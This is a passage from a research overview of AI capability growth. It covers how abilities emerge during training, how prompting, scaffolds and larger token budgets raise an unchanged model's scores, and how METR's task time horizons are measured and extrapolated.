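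Chen and colleagues then tested whether the grammar skills depended on these heads. When they penalised attention to grammatically related words throughout training, neither change clearly appeared. After 100,000 steps, this model scored 67% on BLiMP and the normal one scored 74%. Guessing scores 50%, so this model still had about 70% of the normal model's advantage over guessing. The heads therefore matter for grammar but account for only part of the final skill. Rewarding the same kind of attention throughout training did not improve the grammar score and made the loss much worse.

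### Many small steps under a smooth curve

If models learn some things suddenly, why is the loss so smooth? Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that knowledge comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta. A model either has a piece or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful pieces first. They assume that the share of tokens that depend on piece number k is

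p = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. After a model has learned the first n pieces, the part of the loss it can still remove is roughly proportional to n^(−α). This is a power law, like those that fit the loss in scaling experiments.

In an invented case, α is 0.5, and a token has a loss of 5 if the model lacks the piece needed to predict it and 1 if the model has that piece.

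| Pieces learned | Tokens whose piece is missing | Average loss | Fall in average loss from the next piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.6% | 1.945 | 0.042 |
| 100 | 7.6% | 1.305 | 0.0015 |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 1.097 | 0.00005 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 1.031 | 0.0000015 |

Learning each piece causes the same jump, from 5 to 1, on the tokens that need it. The eleventh piece would make a visible notch in the average, but the change from the thousand-and-first would be too small to notice. This also suggests that the bump from induction heads comes so early and is so rare because few skills are useful on as much text as copying a repeated phrase.

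Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task of this kind with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Small networks learned each subtask suddenly, yet their average loss followed a power law. In the Pythia language models, the loss on some tokens fell abruptly at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes, perhaps because those tokens depend on several pieces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that learning might instead be fundamentally gradual, and they call the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete probably their riskiest. Some of the sharp drops could also be noise, since there was only one run at each size.

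*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts well how fast loss falls with network size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. A rival model, in which each new skill takes about the same time to learn, predicts the effect of training steps better but also disagrees with some observations.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for the small steps directly. They split each change in loss into contributions from different directions in parameter space, then grouped tokens whose contributions changed at similar times. In a 9-million-parameter network learning three-digit addition, one group consisted almost entirely of digits that required carrying a one. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves did not separate this skill. A 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia also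 showed changes in particular grammatical constructions while the loss on the same tokens stayed smooth.

The count of hidden breakthroughs is less convincing than these examples. The formula finds the point where a curve bends most sharply, and every curve has such a point, even if the bend is gentle. It therefore shows when the largest change happened but not whether that change was sudden.

### Larger models and reinforcement learning

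Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, an openly released model with 7 billion parameters, and found no single moment when it began to generalise. The delay between a low training loss and better scores on related questions differed across groups of training data. The analysis used only ten checkpoints, so a sudden jump between two of them would look much like gradual improvement.

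In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that Li and colleagues tested the checkpoints only after extra fine-tuning, which may have affected the results. They ran a cleaner test on models with 35 to 130 million parameters. For five of six grammatical rules, the models reached 80% accuracy sooner on examples whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text than on examples whose key phrase had not. This is good evidence that generalising takes longer than memorising, but it doesn't show that generalisation happens suddenly.

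A striking recent example comes from reinforcement learning. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary training with a pass-or-fail reward didn't help, since there were no successes to reinforce. The team began instead by giving partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to pass or fail. For about 450 steps the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The team saw the same pattern in models of other families and sizes.

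Sun and colleagues think the model suddenly discovered the key strategy. Some of the speed of the improvement may instead come from the training method. Each training step used 768 attempts, so at a success rate of one in 10,000, only about one step in 13 would contain any success to learn from. At one in 100, a typical step would contain seven or eight. Improvement would speed up as successes became more common, so the score could look flat for hundreds of steps before rising sharply. The overall success rate isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

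The choice of training problems can also make such jumps more or less likely. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) proved for a simplified transformer that a smooth range of difficulty produces steady progress, because success on easier problems makes slightly harder ones learnable. Large gaps in difficulty produce long plateaus followed by jumps. Their multiplication experiments showed the same pattern. Models trained on a full range of number lengths improved steadily, while those trained on a few widely separated lengths stalled, and some never mastered the longer ones. This may be why Khatri and colleagues saw smooth curves when they trained on a large collection of mathematics problems.

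None of these studies followed a frontier model through training, so they provide no direct evidence of how often such jumps occur in the largest systems.

### From a component to a whole model

The jumps in components are real, since some remain under continuous metrics and blocking or removing the component takes away much of the ability. A jump in overall ability would require either many components forming at once or one component on which many abilities depend. Induction heads come closest to the second case, but they produced only a small bump in the loss. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on different material at different times, as far as ten checkpoints can show. Neither result rules out a shared threshold later in training, such as the one Du and colleagues found for four of their tests.

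A sudden change during training also does not always appear as a jump between released models. Every large language model forms induction heads long before its release, so users never see a version without them. But if a company had released Power and colleagues' division network after 100,000 steps, and then a second version trained for a million, the first would have been almost useless on new problems and the second nearly perfect, although they differed only in length of training.

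## Experiments that raise the ability of an unchanged model

A model's performance can also improve without further training when someone finds a better way to use it. Its parameters stay the same, so the gain must come from the text people give it, the software around it or the amount of computing it can use on each problem. Researchers call the search for such gains elicitation.

### Asking for the working

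The best-known discovery of this kind was reported in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, January 2022). The prompt contained eight solved problems, much like prompts used since GPT-3, but with the reasoning written out before each answer. One example explained that two cans of three tennis balls make six, and that five plus six is eleven. An ordinary prompt would have given only the answer, 11. The model then wrote out its reasoning for the new problem too. With this change, the largest version of PaLM solved 56.9% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems, up from 17.9%.

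Wei and colleagues also tested simpler explanations. The model did no better than usual when it wrote a row of dots as long as the required equation before answering, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain. Writing the reasoning after the answer did not help either. They read 50 of LaMDA's correct solutions and found sound reasoning in 48.

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that the solved examples were unnecessary. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model continue. They then gave the model the question and its reasoning again, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", to get a final answer. They tested this on 12 sets of problems, mostly with text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Its score rose from 17.7%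 to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

Not all of the published gains are real. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need common knowledge, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt seemed to raise the score from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when Kojima and colleagues used a plainer closing phrase, the model scored 54.3% without the sentence and 52.3% with it, so the original closing phrase had caused the low score of 12.7%. On MultiArith, the sentence still raised the score from 22.7% to 79.3% with the plainer phrase.

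Wei and colleagues found that written reasoning helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters, although PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version also gained. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and often scored lower than when they answered directly, so anyone who had tested the method only on a small model would have concluded that it does harm.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A rise of 39 points on one test is hard to compare with a rise of seven on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore convert such gains into training compute. Take a model trained with compute C, and measure its score with the new technique. Then estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is

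CEG = C′ / C

On GSM8K, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scores higher when prompted to write out its reasoning than the 540-billion-parameter PaLM does with ordinary prompts. Both models were trained on the same 780 billion tokens, so the larger one took about 540/62 = 8.7 times as much compute to train. On this benchmark, written reasoning therefore improves the smaller model at least as much as a roughly ninefold increase in training compute would.

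This estimate is probably too high, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge, because the 540-billion-parameter version was trained on too little text for its size, only 1.4 tokens per parameter compared with Chinchilla's 20. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, models with the same two losses but a better balance of parameters and training text would differ about fivefold in compute. A company that triples its training compute every year would still need about a year and a half to achieve that increase.

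The table gives examples from the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: solved examples | About 2 to over 26 | 5 to 50 times |
| Prompting: written reasoning | Over 9 on many tests, over 67 on one | Up to 10 times |
| Tools: calculator, search engine, calendar and others | 1 (no gain) to over 20 | About the same |
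| Tools: web browser | Over 13 | About the same |
| Scaffold: an agent that explores and revises several solutions | Over 10 | About 80 times |
| Extra sampling: 100 solutions, from which a second model picks one | Over 26 | About 200 times |
| Extra sampling: 1,000 times as many candidate programs | Over 100 | About 1,000 times |

In some rows, the model was not quite unchanged. These results required further training, either to teach the model to use the tools or to teach the second model to pick solutions, but this used only about 0.1% of the original training compute or less.

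Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single figure. Their measure exaggerates gains on tests where larger models do barely better than smaller ones, because matching even a small improvement on such tests would take a huge increase in compute. When they re-estimated the benefit of written reasoning with data from newer models, the gains were smaller. They could not give a figure for most scaffolds, because a model without tools cannot attempt the task.

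### Different software, same model

Researchers can compare scaffolds directly by using the same model in each. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) did this with GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench, a collection of bugs from real Python projects. On a 300-task subset, the model fixed 11% of the bugs when it worked through an ordinary command line and 18% when it used commands designed for language models. These commands showed 100 lines of a file at a time, kept search results short and rejected edits with syntax errors.

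Some designs that suit people were bad for the model. When a search tool showed its results one at a time, the model tended to go through all of them, and it fixed fewer bugs than with no search tool (12.0% against 15.7%). The scaffold also affected which model scored higher. On the full benchmark, Claude 3 Opus did better than GPT-4 Turbo when each model had to write a fix in one go from a few retrieved files (3.8% against 1.3%), but GPT-4 Turbo did better with SWE-agent (12.5% against 10.5%).

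The scaffold, which many recent papers call a harness, has since made less difference in most comparisons. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects software repair scores that range from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o, depending on the scaffold, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. High scores have less room to vary, but the difference is also smaller when measured in odds of success. The best scaffold multiplied GPT-4o's odds by 2.1 compared with the worst, and Claude's by 1.3.

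Results for newer models are similar. *ShellBench* (2026) tested eleven current models in five scaffolds and found that scores typically shifted by 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points from a model's own average, and by 9.2 points at most. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many benchmarks, the range between models was 5.2 times the range between scaffolds. Commercial products don't seem to have an advantage either. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, compared these two programming assistants with the plain scaffolds it normally uses, and neither assistant did significantly better.

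There are some large exceptions. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted before collecting any data that the scaffold would matter less for more capable models, but found no such pattern. On the harder of two sets of general-assistant tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 points across three scaffolds, or by 14 points when runs affected by a software fault are included. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools from the others. Starace turned reasoning off in every model, which may have made scaffolds with a separate planning step more useful than usual.

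The biggest difference comes from *AutoLab* (2026), a set of long research and engineering tasks. The model Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 out of 1 on them in one scaffold and 0.64 in another. The better scaffold had a prompt written for this kind of task, and scaffolds differed greatly in how long they encouraged a model to keep trying.

Even a modest effect can change the ranking of leading models when their scores are close. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.5's score varied by 9.5 points between scaffolds, while six leading models in a single scaffold were within 4.9 points of one another.

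### More tokens for each task

A tester can also keep the scaffold and let the agent work for longer. Most tests stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens, counting both what it reads and what it writes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has raised this limit in several sets of experiments. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues used limits 10 to 1,000 times higher than usual on seven benchmarks. Their software summarised earlier work when an agent's memory filled up and let the agent answer more than once. Newer models usually made better use of the extra tokens, so a fixed limit can understate the ability of each new generation by more than the last.

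The token limit affects estimates of the pace of progress as well as individual scores. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, this length rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one model, and from about 2 hours to 14 for the most capable models. The trend line across models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A laboratory that raised its limits midway through a series of releases could therefore mistake its change of method for faster progress.

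Success appears to rise smoothly with the token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, which requires no technical skill from the person running the agent.

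Longer runs do not always help. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, and its result on software tasks barely changed. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that hit its token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at one set of hacking tasks, yet gained almost nothing from a much larger budget. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within the usual limit. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an attack. In some of the experiments, including those on hacking, the software told the agent whether its answer was correct, but people often don't have this feedback when working on real problems.

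### New ability or old ability revealed

Researchers disagree about whether any of this counts as a jump in AI capability. One side judges capability by what people can get from the deployed model. By adding the sentence to their prompts, people could get almost four times as many correct answers on GSM8K from text-davinci-002 without OpenAI changing the model. Any safety test that had used ordinary prompts would have been out of date at once. Davidson and colleagues add that new techniques are often so cheap that many people could find them, and that laws covering only large training runs would miss them.

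The other side replies that the sentence contains no mathematics, so the model must already have had the skill. Once a trick is known, companies train the next model to do it without being asked, and the gain becomes part of the ordinary trend. The next table supports this. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the 2022 sentence on three later models. The first row is Kojima and colleagues' result.

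| Model | GSM8K without the sentence | GSM8K with the sentence | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 10.4% | 40.7% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model | 67.3% | 81.4% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general-purpose but strong at reasoning | 88.6% | 90.9% | 20% |
| Mathstral-7B, trained for mathematics | 83.8% | 86.1% | 14% |

The gain shrank from 30 points to about 2 in the models that are best at reasoning. Part of the decline reflects a lack of room at the top of the scale, which is why the last column falls less steeply. Reasoning models also show little benefit. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared asking models to think step by step with telling them to answer directly, using difficult science questions. Asking for step-by-step thinking raised the scores of OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini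 by about 3 points and lowered the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by 3.3.

Solved examples can now even lower a model's score. Mathstral scored 83.8% without them and at most 74.2% with them, apparently because the examples made it imitate an unfamiliar style. A tester who still uses the best method of 2022 may therefore underestimate a newer model.

Results on GSM8K also support the second view. An older system, which combined a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a second model that checked its solutions, had already scored 55%. PaLM's 56.9% was a large improvement for PaLM but raised the best published score by only about two points. Soon afterwards, researchers raised PaLM's score to 74.4% by having it solve each problem several times and taking the most common answer.

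The second view is useful for extrapolating from one release to the next. It is little help in deciding whether a particular model is safe to release, because a trick can give that model an ability before its successor has it without the trick. Some discoveries may also change the trend itself. Reasoning models, which developed from the practice of having models write out their reasoning, may have changed the pace of progress.

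Building a technique into a model can also make the model dependent on particular software. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites an experiment in which models fine-tuned on work from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another. A test in the wrong scaffold could miss an ability the company had deliberately trained.

### How testers allow for missed ability

Evaluators try to get as much out of a model as a determined user would. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines the target as the ability a motivated bad actor could reach with a comparable amount of prompting, fine-tuning or extra computing. It says nobody knows how much effort is enough, since there is always another improvement to try. METR spent two to three weeks of engineering time adjusting scaffolds for two of the models in its main study and less on the others. It treats its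 results as reasonable lower bounds.

Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, so that protective measures start before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. They cite Anthropic's 2023 rules, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a warning threshold as reached if it passed half the tasks. The buffer works only if the test measures the model's real ability reasonably closely. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% with 50 million. Under the 10% rule, that model would fail the task with the smaller budget and pass with the larger one.

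AISI now tests models at several token budgets and checks whether the success rate is still rising at the largest one. If it is, the score is a lower bound on the model's ability. In AISI's hacking tests, a run limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so most of the expense comes from the number of tasks and repetitions. AISI and the security company Irregular also look for the budget with the lowest cost per success, because beyond it the agent is mostly continuing attempts that have already gone wrong.

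Not all evaluators take such care yet. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of academic papers that evaluate AI, criticizes authors for typically not saying how they elicited a model's abilities, so their results describe only one test set-up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks on this point because the company listed prompting, fine-tuning and tools among its methods but offered no evidence that they would match an attacker's efforts.

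Undiscovered techniques are harder to allow for. Fine-tuning on the task can reveal some abilities that no known prompt brings out, and larger budgets can reveal others, but neither establishes the most a model can do. Davidson and colleagues suggested that researchers look for a ceiling on the total improvement such techniques can give, which companies could use to decide how large a buffer they need.

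## Measurements of how long a task AI agents can finish

Comparing AI models across releases requires a scale that gives meaningful scores to models as far apart as GPT-2 and today's agents, and ordinary benchmarks saturate too quickly for that. METR instead rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured this way, that the model completes half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the work is, not how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

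### Timing people and testing agents

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks. The shortest 66 take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, take between a minute and 30 hours. One of these, writing a script to convert data from one format to another, takes 56 minutes. The remaining seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each.

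METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the longer tasks, and its own staff timed the shortest ones. Together they made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by people who succeeded. It had no such times for 21 tasks, so researchers estimated their lengths.

Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a pass or a fail. To find the horizon, METR fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results:

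p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. The table gives results for an invented agent.

| Human time for the task | Attempts passed | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 16 minutes | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| 64 minutes | 50% | 1 to 1 |
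| 256 minutes | 25% | 1 to 3 |
| 1,024 minutes | 10% | 1 to 9 |

Each time the tasks get four times longer, the agent's odds of success fall by two-thirds, which gives a β of 0.79. The agent's 50% horizon is 64 minutes. Its 80% horizon is about 11 minutes, the task length at which the curve reaches odds of 4 to 1.

The time a task takes humans is a rough guide to how hard it is for an AI agent. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

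### Doubling times

Kwa and colleagues tested 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Horizons grew roughly exponentially with release date, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). METR reports that an exponential fitted the data much better than a linear trend or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date.

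Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the line than in the horizon of any one model. If the suite's tasks are unusually hard for models relative to how long they take humans, every model's measured horizon will be too short, but the ratios between models will change little.

METR (2026) released an updated version, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. It has 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original suite. METR also switched to different testing software, but most of the changes in the estimates came from the new mix of tasks and from chance. The last column of the next table shows yearly growth, calculated from the fact that a quantity with a doubling time of d days grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) a year.

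| Version | Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| Old suite, later models added | 2023 onwards | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, with old estimates for the earliest models | 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17-fold |

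*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gave a further update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

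### Too few long tasks

By February 2026, a progress report from METR (2026) already described the 1.1 suite as nearly saturated. When an agent passes most of the tasks, there are few failures for estimating the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. The longest tasks are also the least well measured, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

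The problem had become serious by the time METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate as "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. If METR had only five 16-hour tasks to use, and success fell with task length as it did for the invented agent, a model that solved two of them would have a horizon of about 10 hours, and one that solved three would have a horizon of about 27. METR's real estimate also uses the shorter tasks, but these provide little information about an agent that passes nearly all of them.

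The interval from 8.5 to 55 hours covers 2.7 doublings, or nearly a year of progress at the rate since 2023. A model six months ahead of the trend could therefore get results on this suite similar to those of a model exactly on the trend. METR now warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Near the ceiling, the results also depend more on how METR analyses them. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it has little effect on a trend that covers a dozen doublings but matters more in comparisons between models released a few months apart.

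### Human time as a measure of difficulty

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested whether the trend holds when the analysis includes the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since an error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would make them 2.3 times longer or shorter.

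The horizon estimates also depend on METR's decision to count only successful human attempts. People often fail the longest tasks, and those who succeed may be faster than the average professional. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures lengthened horizons by 28 to 47%. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. If it had, the human times for the longest tasks would be too short, and the real growth in horizons would be faster than the published figure.

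The scale may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each task is for AI, and compared this with the human times. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

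Leading models crossed that easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, as the horizon on the new suite rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the apparent acceleration after 2023 may therefore come from the measurement scale, but the easy stretch cannot explain the pace since early 2025. By METR's central estimates, the horizon rose from 2 hours for o3 in April 2025 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, still doubling about every four months.

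### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

The most common criticism of the graph is that its tasks are unlike most jobs. They mainly involve software, a program can score them, and the instructions contain everything the agent needs. Nobody else is working on the same problem, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences.

Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of messiness by scoring the longer tasks on 16 factors, such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Agents did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This supports the growth trend in time horizons more than the horizons themselves, although even the messiest tasks in the suite were marked automatically.

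Familiarity with a project makes a larger difference. Outside professionals took 5 to 18 times longer to fix a few problems in METR's own software than the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and an outsider 81. The agents' results matched the outsiders' times. At those ratios, a two-hour horizon would correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of work by someone who knows the project well. METR therefore compares the agents to a new hire or a freelancer.

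Horizons also differ between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other benchmarks, including tests of self-driving and computer use, often with less detailed data. METR found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

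Doubling times can also differ between sets of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of the SWE-bench software bugs, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days, roughly half the 143 days they found for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suspect that the difference comes from the estimates of how long humans take. SWE-bench's annotators guessed how long someone familiar with the software would need to fix each bug, and their guesses were especially low for the easiest bugs. This shortens the measured horizons of weak models and makes later progress look faster.

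The choice of a 50% success rate is easier to defend. In the original study, horizons at 80% were four to six times shorter but doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as horizons at 50%. At that rate, a fivefold difference means that models can do tasks of a given length at 80% reliability about 16 months after they can do them at 50%. The graph doesn't help people who need 99% reliability. METR says measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

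Data from inside AI companies pose a stronger challenge to METR's measurements. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) collects figures from OpenAI and Google on how their models perform on real research work. According to Faisal, these figures show that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's graph are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

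Part of that difference may come from how the comparison was made. Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons, so the estimates are not METR's own measurements. If the companies' figures refer to the time their own staff would need, the staff's familiarity with the work could alone account for a factor of 5 to 18. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that are impossible as set. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

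These replies concern the length of the horizon, but Naam also challenges the trend, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated horizons did. The data cover only a few months at one company, and staff may give harder work to better models, which would hide some of the improvement. Still, this is direct evidence that horizons may grow more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks.

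Current models fell short in two tests from November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real assignments from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But a fixed standard can hide steady improvement. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

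### One exponential, two or a rising rate

In the Time Horizon 1.1 figures, the doubling time is 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. This suggests a steadily rising rate, but the estimates with later starts rely on fewer models. Kwa and colleagues had only seven from 2024 and early 2025. Larger token budgets can also steepen a trend, as AISI found with its hacking tasks.

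The mix of tasks also matters. A rough check is to split the record at GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and compare only the first and last models in each part.

| Task suite | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 203 days per doubling | 172 days per doubling | 1.2 |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 222 days per doubling | 151 days per doubling | 1.5 |

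Both rows cover the same models, and METR did not retest GPT-2. On the new tasks, GPT-4's horizon was 35% shorter and Opus 4.5's was 11% longer, enough to turn a slight acceleration into a clear one. METR considers the new suite better but acknowledges that its spread of difficulty probably differs somewhat from the old suite's.

Both suites show faster growth after 2023, so a single exponential from 2019 is now hard to defend. Two exponentials describe the estimates more simply than a continuously rising growth rate. The doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) reported in November 2026 is no shorter than the 89 days found for models since 2024, although the suites are different. Epoch AI has formally compared such curves on both its own index and METR's time horizons.

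Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006). This could have been a one-time jump or an early sign of a steeper slope. The next table projects both possibilities forward from o3's horizon of 121 minutes on the new suite.

| Later model | If the horizon doubles every 207 days | If it doubles every 131 days | METR's estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
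| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.2 hours | 6.5 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 5.4 hours | 9.6 hours | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

The result for Opus 4.5 fits either explanation. The result for Opus 4.6 fits the steeper slope better, because 5.4 hours is at the very edge of its interval. The estimate and interval for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra's forecast for the whole of 2026 already looked too low by March, but Cotra warns against taking the 12-hour estimate literally.

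Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had more than twice its time horizon. At the rate of progress since 2023, that gain would have taken between five and six months, so Opus 4.6 was about three months ahead of the trend. This may be chance, because the interval around its estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. For Mythos Preview, METR could establish only that the horizon is at least 16 hours. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 16 would take only eight weeks at the same rate, but the true figure could be higher, so a jump is still possible.

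The record contains no jump equal to several years of progress, even though companies changed their methods a great deal. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls having thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached between two and four hours that month. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer record, and saw no very large jumps.

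A lasting change in slope can make a forecast as wrong as a jump can. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended the long-run trend, and their central estimate was that the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) in mid-2029. If the best models reached 40 hours in November 2026 and the horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, it will reach 167 hours in about August 2027.

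## Composite capability indices and the change of pace since 2024

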